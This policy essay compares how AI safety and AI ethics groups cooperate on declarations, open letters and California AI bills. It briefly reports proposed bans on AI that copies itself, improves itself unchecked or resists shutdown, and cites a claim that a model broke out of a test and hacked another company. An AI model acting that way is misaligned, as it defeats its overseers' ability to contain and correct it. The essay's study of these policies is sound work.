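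The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future of AI, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had noticed that companies' views dominated other events through their size and money. By contrast, the institute's 23 principles for AI research, which it drew up at Asilomar in California in 2017, had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and of people from Google, Intel and Apple. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, said that some of those former colleagues now run the corporations racing to build AGI.

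This change is better evidence of concern about corporate power than anything in the text, because the institute gave up access it once valued. But the institute still accepted signers from industry. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI at Microsoft, is one of the four people named at the top of the declaration's website.

The declaration groups its 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, the concentration of power, everyday human life (especially childhood and family), personal freedom, and the duties and liability of AI companies.

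Dawn carried a report by the news agency AFP that put the number of principles at 34, probably because a version on the Future of Life Institute's website for the meeting lists the principle about honest claims of capability twice.

The first theme covers most of what safety researchers want. The signers would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. This repeats, almost word for word, a demand the institute published in 2025, which Bengio and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also signed. The signers would also require an off-switch for powerful systems and ban AI that copies itself, improves itself without human direction, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction.

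One principle in the declaration forbids developers to irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its own future. This comes close to the usual definition of existential risk, although neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the declaration. A union official could support the principle without having heard of the academic literature behind it.

Ethics scholars will recognise several of the demands Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would be liable for defects, false claims about capability and inadequate safety controls. Time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that take years to appear. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Other principles oppose monopolies,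 government bailouts and companies' influence over the rules that bind them.

The same scholars would also notice gaps in the declaration. It does not require companies to document their training data, as the scholars had asked, although it would give people the right to delete their personal data from training sets. It also does not mention the gig workers, the people who filter chatbots' output or the migrants at digitally policed borders.

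### The missing word

None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, race, sex or bias. This is the largest gap in the declaration as evidence of shared values, since discrimination is the harm that ethics scholars have documented most thoroughly.

The declaration would still offer some protection to a Black job applicant whom screening software rejects because of her race. The employer could not use the software as an excuse, because one principle forbids companies to treat AI as a shield against liability. Another would let her find out why the system harmed her and who was responsible. But to hold the developer liable, she would have to persuade a court that racial bias is a "defect", the term used in the principle on developers' liability. She would also have to suspect bias in the first place, and she might instead assume that she was a weak candidate, because nothing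 in the declaration obliges anyone to compare rejection rates across groups.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the principles but published its own statement beside them. It warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes," called for the protection of workers' civil rights, and refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. Gebru and her co-authors had also rejected the claim of inevitability in 2023. The federation as a whole did not sign. Nguyen first reported that it had, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and then corrected the article.

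The way the declaration was agreed may explain the omission. Even its least popular position won approval from 94 per cent of the 90 people present, so about five objected. A group that includes both progressive Democrats and allies of Bannon can agree that widely only by leaving out whatever divides it, and policy against discrimination divides Americans sharply. Nguyen does not report whether anyone proposed an anti-discrimination principle.

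Javorsky repeatedly heard from guests that unless they got AI right first, "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues." By "other issues," many of them probably meant abortion or taxes. An ethics scholar could hear this as the ranking that Loi and colleagues object to, which puts one danger ahead of everything else.

Another possible reason is language. Catherine Bracy, who heads the campaign group TechEquity and is on the meeting's guest list, argues in *The Critics are Right* that the American left talks about AI in terms such as "algorithmic bias" that have no emotional force for most people. She still thinks the left cannot win without the analysis behind those terms. If drafters followed only her advice about language, they would drop the problem along with the term. The institute's poll found large majorities in favour of the declaration's principles, but it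 does not show how voters would have received a principle on discrimination in plainer words.

### Agreement in words

Some principles that nobody objected to, such as child protection, may have meant different things to different signers. A mother whose son became dependent on a chatbot wants companies to stop designing products that hook children. Others who use the same words want to keep children away from material about being gay or transgender. Spitfire News, which covers internet culture, accuses the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of insinuating that this is the real purpose of a child-safety bill she co-sponsors. Its reporter adds that Democrats supply the votes to pass such laws but seldom decide how officials enforce them.

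The principle on AI personhood would forbid granting AI systems legal personhood and would also forbid companies to build systems that deserve it. A conservative Christian may support this because he thinks only human beings have souls, and a labour lawyer because a company could use an AI with its own legal identity to avoid responsibility. Some effective altruists count AI welfare among neglected moral problems, and signing would require them to compromise, at least on whether a machine that deserved rights should have them.

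The Future of Life Institute alone wrote the preamble, which denounces an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres had made a similar charge against transhumanists, and the institute's critics have often accused people in its own circle of sharing those beliefs. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended the New Orleans meeting, also opposes transhumanism. Gebru and Torres object to its roots in eugenics. The press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who objects that transhumanism would replace "the human person and our families". The three groups share an opponent, but at least two of them have different reasons.

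Signers of the document commit to little. Under the preamble, the Future of Life Institute states that signers agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so someone who dislikes the ban on superintelligence can sign and treat the ban as a detail.

### Scholars and campaigners among the signers

The declaration's website has listed 908 people and 313 organisations, far more than met in New Orleans. The organisations named in the press release are unions, churches and advocacy groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union and helped draft the declaration, told Nguyen that lawmakers could ignore one union on child safety but would be nervous if several unions, religious organisations and conservatives acted together.

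This is a political alliance of the kind Haas classes as a social movement, and it is poor evidence about researchers. The scholars Hardin names, Bengio and Stuart Russell, are both from the safety side. The person closest to AI ethics is Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who earlier co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre highly critical of the industry. When AI Now helped launch a joint plan against the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025, its directors demanded a policy that put ordinary Americans' needs "over corporate profits". Whittaker could therefore sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration's second theme without changing her views. Her signature is still one of the more informative ones, because she risked some of her friends' good opinion by putting her name beside Bannon's.

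Hardin's list does not include Gebru, Bender or Mitchell. Their absence from a press release proves little, since they may have refused, signed later or never been invited. But their published objections would give them good reason to refuse. Gebru thinks that talk of superintelligence helps companies sell faulty products, and the declaration's third principle treats superintelligence as something companies might build. The manifesto *Stanford, are you awake?*, which appears on a Stanford website for critical research on AI, argues that funding from AI companies and effective altruist groups has drawn disproportionate attention to superintelligence and catastrophic threats, and away from AI's material consequences. People who believe this would be reluctant to sign a statement convened by a safety organisation, even if they liked its section on liability.

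The Future of Life Institute's website for the meeting has biographies of the participants, a dozen of whom worked for the institute. Others came from safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The list also included Katja Grace of AI Impacts and David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who had initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

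Civil rights and privacy groups also attended. The list included the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics, the director of the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and the American Civil Liberties Union's head of analytics, whose team does technical work on algorithmic justice. The few professors worked on subjects such as genomics, psychology and public policy. The people safety researchers met there who worked on present harms were therefore mostly campaigners, with very few scholars of those harms.

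One guest, Colin McGlynn of the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, said in his biography that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason, and that the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" hurts both. Futerman made this argument in 2023. Demand Progress does not claim that the reasons are the same. Aguirre later co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations.

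### A letter from inside the companies

The Future of Life Institute excluded AI companies from its discussions, whereas *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, came from people who work for them. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who signed the letter on the first day were employees of companies that build frontier models. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

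The signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

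Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's count of signers at the three companies that had the most. Trask calculated the percentage of employees who signed by dividing each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

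Many of those employees sell software or manage offices, and would have had less reason to sign than researchers had. Signing also required little sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing in public with his chief executive. Jacob Coxon sacrificed much more for his opinion when he resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the drafters' wording. He thinks they said as much as they could without losing signers and left "emerging risks" ambiguous on purpose. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, disliked the ambiguity. He suspected that the public would take the phrase to mean models that break out of a test and hack another company, as OpenAI's had just done, while some signers meant machines that exterminate humanity. He added that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge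 had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

Even people who all work on AI may therefore have meant different things by signing the letter. It gave ethics scholars less to endorse because it does not cover discrimination, workers or who profits from AI. It also describes companies as victims of competition, whereas Gebru and Whittaker see them as having chosen to compete.

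The request also touches on corporate power. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, noted that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems. Competition law exists partly to stop large firms from agreeing on how much to produce. If the government allowed four AI companies to set the pace together, that could reduce the danger of a runaway system but also protect the four from new competitors. A safety researcher might accept that tradeoff, while a scholar who thinks the companies already have too much power would judge it by who else had a say. The letter leaves that decision to a government that had shown little wish to regulate.

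### The call for a moratorium

On 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks" from the race to build more powerful AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*. He complained that humanity relies almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices, and asked governments to regulate frontier models on the basis of international human rights law.

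On that legal basis, a government that followed Türk would have to deal with discrimination, which human rights treaties forbid, even though the passages in the press didn't mention it. But he seems to have used "existential" more broadly than safety researchers do when he wrote of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He also wrote alone, as an official, so his letter shows what his office is prepared to say and isn't a joint statement.

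A joint statement followed on 29 September. More than 60 organisations and experts supported it, according to the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Its text appears in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group. IFEX is an international network of free-expression organisations.

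The signers want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately and to negotiate a binding treaty. Investors would stop funding it. By frontier AI they mean advanced or autonomous models that could do severe or widespread harm to people. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met:

- independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international safety and human rights standards, and check that people can contain the models and shut them down;
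- companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies look for harm to human rights and the environment throughout the production and use of AI, and they and their executives are liable in civil and criminal law;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it;
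- governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

A safety institute could have written the conditions on containment and self-improving AI, and AlgorithmWatch could have written the one on human rights checks. No other statement in the table covers both sets of concerns in such detail. The signers also cite both in their reasons, writing that experts warn of an existential threat and that AI is already enabling mass fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons, spreading misinformation, eliminating entry-level jobs and concentrating wealth and power.

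In that passage, the signers state the present harms as facts but report the existential threat as something experts warn about, so an organisation that doubts the extinction argument could sign honestly. The day after the statement, however, an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse* appeared on the Business and Human Rights Centre's website. Three years earlier, many human rights campaigners would have called such a headline hype.

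The signers' list of harms oddly leaves out discrimination, even though they name racial justice and gender justice among the fields they work in, along with labour rights, digital rights and others. The fifth condition may cover some of it, since hospitals and banks are two of the places where biased software has done the most damage.

A moratorium on the most advanced models suits safety researchers better than it suits many of the signers' own causes. It would delay the systems that might escape human control, but it would do little for a tenant rejected by a cheap screening program, because her landlord's software is nothing like a frontier model. Organisations that work on tenants' or workers' rights and ask for the moratorium anyway are using some of their influence on a danger that others were first to emphasise, which counts towards the test of weight. Some of them, however, may simply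 see the moratorium as a way to hurt companies they consider too powerful, and it would serve that purpose very well.

The statement is also limited as evidence of common ground. AI safety is not among the fields the signers list, so the statement mostly shows rights organisations adopting safety researchers' demands. Not all such organisations agree. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch in 2026, still regarded talk of existential risk as the industry's most successful strategy. Rights groups often rely on ethics scholars' research, but the scholars do not necessarily support the policies the groups base on it.

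The signers say the moratorium must stay until all five conditions are met. Governments are more likely to offer something smaller, such as a ban on self-improving AI with no duty to check for human rights abuses, and that offer would test the signers' commitment. Rights groups that refused it would only be defending their own clause, but safety researchers who joined them would be giving up a ban they badly want for the sake of people whom AI already harms.

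## Joint campaigns on laws and company conduct

Campaigning for a bill takes more effort than signing a statement, and campaigners often have to decide which clauses to give up. The most evidence comes from California, because its legislators have considered dozens of AI bills since 2024 and several of the largest AI companies are based there.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, dealt with catastrophes. Developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model would have had to test whether it could enable severe harm and take reasonable precautions. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, about 80 researchers explained when a developer would have had to pay for damage. Four things had to be true:

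- the model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a crime that an AI carried out on its own, or something equally grave;
- the developer spent more than $100 million and 10^26 arithmetic operations on training it, which was more computation than any model of the time had used;
- nobody could have done the same harm with a search engine, a weak model or public information;
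- the developer failed to take reasonable care.

SB 1047 would not have helped people harmed by cheaper systems. If a small firm's triage software had turned patients away because of their race, those patients would have had to rely on ordinary negligence and discrimination law.

The bill still had sponsors from outside the safety field, alongside the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. One was Economic Security Action California, which campaigns for economic justice and against concentrated corporate power. It wanted the public computing cluster that the bill included for universities and small firms. Another sponsor was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have used algorithms to decide which defendants stayed in jail before trial. It had therefore campaigned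 on a present harm before it took up catastrophic risk.

The academics said they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed their letter, as did William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism. Two computer scientists known for work on justice also signed. Lydia Liu has shown that lending rules meant to be fair can leave the groups they are meant to protect worse off, and Pratyusha Ria Kalluri has urged researchers to ask how AI shifts power. People like them had a reason to sign that did not depend on any forecast. The argument in the letter was that when AI does harm, somebody bears the loss, and as far as possible this should not be the victim.

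Liu's and Kalluri's signatures are good evidence about the two of them but weak evidence about their field, because most of the other signers study machine learning, law or philosophy.

Meta and Google wrote to legislators against SB 1047, as did more than 130 startup founders with the incubator Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). State senators had already approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the safety side, reports that OpenAI also opposed the bill, that Elon Musk's X.AI supported it, and that Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but eventually came out in favour.

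### The fight over open models

The most serious objection to SB 1047 came from people who wanted developers to keep releasing open-weight models. A company that published a model's weights could not control what strangers did with it, so it might stop publishing them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the restrictions a "death knell" for academic AI. She asked how universities would train students without access to proper models and data, when they already had far less data and computing power than the big companies (CalChamber, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported a related complaint that the bill could leave a few rich corporations in control of AI.

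Opponents also appealed to safety. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that researchers need open models to study how AI works internally, and that the bill would phase out open models near the frontier.

The academics who supported the bill replied that a company cannot take back a model it has released openly. Many of them worked with open models every day, but they thought researchers might have to accept, as scientists in other fields sometimes do, that some work is too risky. They also objected to companies making these decisions without answering for the consequences.

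Both sides therefore claimed to be resisting corporate power. Li's argument has a weakness here, because a university that studies Meta's open models depends on Meta continuing to release them. But the bill's supporters offered her students little in return except a planned computing cluster that did not exist yet. The same clause cannot satisfy both people who value openness as a check on companies and people who fear releases that can't be undone.

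Li is better known for building AI than for studying its injustices, and she had recently founded an AI company, but many ethics scholars share her position on open models. Other opponents adopted the distraction argument. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms".

In the same session, California's legislators considered a bill on discrimination by automated systems, but it failed. Nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield, the dating company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Only a few companies train models that cost $100 million, but thousands use software to choose staff or customers, so laws against present harms tend to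 have more opponents than laws on frontier AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the discrimination bill, said its failure left "gaping holes" in California's rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after a debate that exposed divisions among AI researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He supported the bill's aims but objected that it covered only the most expensive models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions about people. Ethics scholars make a similar complaint about safety policy, but here the objection helped defeat a bill that some of them had supported.

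### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li to recommend a different approach. Wiener used their report in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also creates a way for companies and the public to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

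*California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, calls SB 53 a "pared down" version of SB 1047. Wiener had dropped the clause that would have made developers pay for a catastrophe. An early version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans, but that requirement was dropped too. Without these clauses, the law no longer threatened to make anyone liable for releasing an open model. Li and Wiener could agree on disclosure because it did not require them to settle the question that had divided them.

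Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored SB 1047 and, after it was vetoed, sponsored SB 53. They also kept working for the public computing cluster, which SB 53 directs the state to plan. A shared opponent could explain their alliance in the first year and may explain it in the second. But the two organisations could have parted after the veto, and the economic campaigners instead spent another year on a bill mostly about catastrophic risk.

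However, neither organisation is a group of researchers. Encode dropped "Justice" from its name between the two bills. A change of name is weak evidence of a change of purpose, but Encode's later work was mostly on frontier AI.

### Whistleblowers and outside testers

Employees of AI companies see dangers that outsiders can't, and both fields have members who suffered for speaking about them. Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to support open criticism and to stop retaliating against people who disclose risks after internal complaints fail. About half of the signers stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused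 to sign and was prepared to lose his shares.

The three best-known people to endorse the letter, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, all came from the safety side. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, welcomed the idea of protection but argued that the signers had avoided the substantial problems with AI and should start by saying publicly what worried them.

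SB 53 gave the signers some of what they wanted. It protects employees who disclose significant dangers to health and safety from frontier models, such as an engineer who reports that a model can help make a pathogen. That clause doesn't cover someone who finds that a company's hiring tool rejects older women, but California's general whistleblower law already protects people who report an employer for breaking the law. Safety researchers needed a new law more urgently because building a dangerous model, unlike discrimination, is often legal.

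Protecting outside testers serves both fields more evenly. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. A researcher may break a company's terms of use by prompting a chatbot thousands of times to see whether it describes Black job applicants less favourably, or by trying to get instructions for a weapon. Neither field would have to give anything up for a promise that covered both kinds of testing, so the policy is easy to agree on but a poor test of how much either would concede to the other.

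### OpenAI and its charity

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 added a company that the non-profit controlled. It later proposed to hand control to a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. In April 2025, lawyers, economists, campaigners and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change in *Not for Private Gain* (2025).

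The signers argued that OpenAI's plan would change who could hold the company accountable. The non-profit's directors had a legal duty to serve humanity, which an attorney general could enforce. Under the plan, the directors would have had to consider shareholders' profits too, and shareholders would have been the ones able to sue if they disliked how the directors balanced the two. The signers also wanted to keep the limit on investors' profits, the non-profit's ownership of any AGI, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that came close to building AGI first.

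The 35 people and two organisations that signed came from both sides of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. Hinton and Russell signed, as did Kokotajlo and nine others who had worked at OpenAI. So did the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Oversight Project, Joan Neal of a Catholic social justice group, and Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Margaret Mitchell, whom Fortune identifies as Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, is the signer best known for research in AI ethics.

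Mitchell's signature is more informative than most because she had objected to the pause letter's priorities two years earlier and, in February 2025, had co-written a paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. *Not for Private Gain* is about who should control AGI if OpenAI builds it, and its signers quoted Sam Altman's confident forecasts at length. She could sign without believing the forecasts, because a company that breaks a promise to the public does wrong whether or not it ever builds AGI. The letter does not mention discrimination, exploited workers or other present harms, so she supported it even though it offered no direct protection against the harms she studies.

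OpenAI had tried to offer something to people who cared less about AGI, saying that its plan would make the non-profit one of the richest in history and fund work on health care, education and science, especially in California. The signers answered that no price could make up for losing control. They said the sale was like a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

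In August, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian non-profit, philanthropic and labour groups, organised another letter with the April letter's lead authors and the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. More than 100 people and groups signed it, according to Encode (2025). The signatories asked for openness about OpenAI's restructuring, which suited both those worried about control of AGI and those worried about the charity's money.

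The campaigners won part of what they wanted. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and in October the two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring. The non-profit still appoints the directors, but it owns only about a quarter of the company, and investors' profits are no longer capped. The letters were one of several influences, as the attorneys general were already investigating and Musk was suing OpenAI.

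The campaign led to legal bills, which are hard on small organisations. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised it, including the safety campaigners Encode and the Midas Project and a community charity, the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics.

This campaign targeted only one company, and the choice of OpenAI explains much of its breadth. People who disliked OpenAI for using artists' work could join people who feared its models. The best sign of longer-lasting cooperation is that three groups represented among the April signers, the Center for Humane Technology, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, all signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration the next year.

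### State laws and Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Encode and Demand Progress campaigned against the ban, as did many civil rights groups, unions and state officials of both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

This was the largest victory the two sides have shared, but it shows less about their values than its size suggests. The ban threatened both SB 53 and every state law against discriminatory software, so a campaigner who cared only about frontier models and one who cared only about hiring software would each have opposed it to protect the laws they wanted.

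Senators came close to separating them. Before the vote, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz worked out a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including ones protecting children online. Blackburn then abandoned it and helped remove the whole ban. Many children's advocates also rejected the compromise, partly because they doubted that the exemption would work, so they might have accepted a better-written one.

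In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give safety researchers more than SB 53 did. Large developers of frontier models would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year and give them unredacted records, and they would face referral to the attorney general.

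Suppose Congress attached another ban on state AI laws to that draft, with no exemption for laws on hiring. A safety researcher would gain the audits she wants and lose a weaker Californian law, while a labour lawyer would lose the state laws that protect his clients and get nothing in return. Safety organisations would give far better evidence of a shared value by refusing this bargain than by opposing the 2025 ban.

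### California's auditors

Wiener dropped the audit duty from SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several other bills that would have required companies to hire independent auditors. The table adds what later happened to SB 1119.

| Bill | What auditors would check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | large frontier developers' own safety plans | became law without the audits |
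| SB 503 | biased AI in health care | lost the audits; still before the legislature in July 2026 |
| AB 1018 | systems that make important decisions about people | still before the legislature in July 2026, with the audits |
| SB 243 | companion chatbots | became law without the audits |
| AB 1064 | companion chatbots for children | an early version had audits; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 1119 | chatbots' safety for children | became law with the audits in September 2026 |

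Both fields had therefore lost the same tool. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no common standards and no way to discipline bad auditors. The committee's staff concluded that the state of the profession was a larger obstacle than any lack of interest in audits. Licensing auditors would answer the groups' objection both to laws on biased health software and to laws on dangerous models.

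California legislators Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they would amend two of their AI bills to work together, in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, published by McNerney's office. McNerney's SB 813 dealt with standards for judging AI systems, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 dealt with a register of auditors. Bauer-Kahan had also written AB 1018, which covered automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The July version of SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

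The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, was very different. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI systems, and a certified developer could have defeated a claim for injury or damage unless it had acted intentionally, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a certified medical system had told a nurse to give the wrong dose, the patient might have received no compensation. The certifiers would have examined risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own, so a company could have earned protection from ordinary lawsuits by guarding against catastrophes.

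Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, sponsored that version and hoped to become a certifier. Its only other supporters were 21 individuals. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, and the Chamber of Commerce both opposed it. The committee's staff explained that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. For background, they drew on both fields, quoting the pause letter at length along with TechEquity's principles, which would put the burden of proof on developers.

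TechEquity's campaigning arm preferred another of McNerney's bills that year. TechEquity Action's *Support for SB 69 (McNerney) Artificial intelligence program* (2025), written with labour and consumer groups, supported a programme to give the attorney general's office its own experts on AI, including its effects on civil rights. The programme would help public lawyers learn enough to bring cases, whereas private certifiers under the original SB 813 would have helped companies win them.

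By July 2026 the bill no longer included the immunity. An audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but would not decide it, so the injured patient could still win. Fathom remained the bill's sponsor, though it had given up the part most valuable to companies. In the meantime, according to the Future of Life Institute's website, Fathom had also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for developers' liability. Opposition from trial lawyers may have forced the change to the bill, whatever Fathom believed.

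The new version drew support from both safety groups and groups focused on present harms. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked that a permanent body could update standards as the technology changed. The bill also had support from Oakland Privacy, two groups concerned with children and media, and Eticas, which audits algorithms for social harm. Eticas and Fathom might both gain work from a market in audits. TechEquity and the unions were not registered supporters, though this isn't evidence that they opposed the bill.

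Encode and the Secure AI Project, both on the safety side, offered support only if McNerney made changes. Encode wanted legislators to choose some members of the commission that would write the standards, so that the governor could not dominate it. McNerney agreed, and the amendment let legislative leaders choose the members who would represent civil society and workers. The academic seat was reserved for someone with AI safety research experience, so a scholar of discrimination would have had to join as a civil society representative.

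TechNet, an association of technology companies, warned that different states would impose conflicting standards. BSA, which represents the software industry, argued in a letter that officials should identify where outside checks were needed before setting up a system to regulate the people who do them.

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that companies could not be left to "grade [their] own homework". Despite the CBS headline, neither law requires anyone to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. From 2029, people who sell audits of compliance with state law must register, and they may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest or check their own earlier work. California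 already forbids discrimination in hiring, so an employer could choose to have a registered auditor test its software for bias.

The commission may also have disappeared, and with it the seat reserved for workers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes working groups and independent verification organisations under a state agency but mentions no commission.

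Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could check. Li had objected to a kill switch in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. After two years of warnings and the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom had moved towards the safety side. His order covered frontier companies but included nothing comparable on decisions about jobs or housing.

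Companies have started to move in the same direction. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed compulsory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The tests would apply only to the most powerful models, those above a certain amount of computation, and would not cover discrimination. The two witnesses to the imaginary audit bill faced the same kind of offer, and safety organisations may soon have to decide whether to take it.

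On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Chamber had also opposed SB 1047 and SB 813. Although unions and safety groups faced the same opponent, they put most of their effort into separate bills.

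### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is meant to last longer than a single bill. It has a chief executive, an executive director and more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and it says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute; Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded; Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation; and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt set up. Its members include AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

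Each of the three words could attract a different group, and the coalition says most about the first two. It complains about power and how wealth is shared, saying that a few corporations are deciding how AI works, who owns people's data and who gets the money AI makes. Its five programmes cover policy, technology, countries other than the United States and China, public messages and markets. None is about discrimination, so a scholar of biased hiring software would have to explain to the other members why her subject belongs under "fair".

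Members have also acted on legislation. In Omidyar Network's letter supporting SB 813 and AB 1405, Deb (2026) wrote that the state would set public-interest goals for AI, such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and that accredited experts would check whether systems met them. Deb did not list fairness, but an auditor who measured accuracy separately for each racial group would find some kinds of discrimination.

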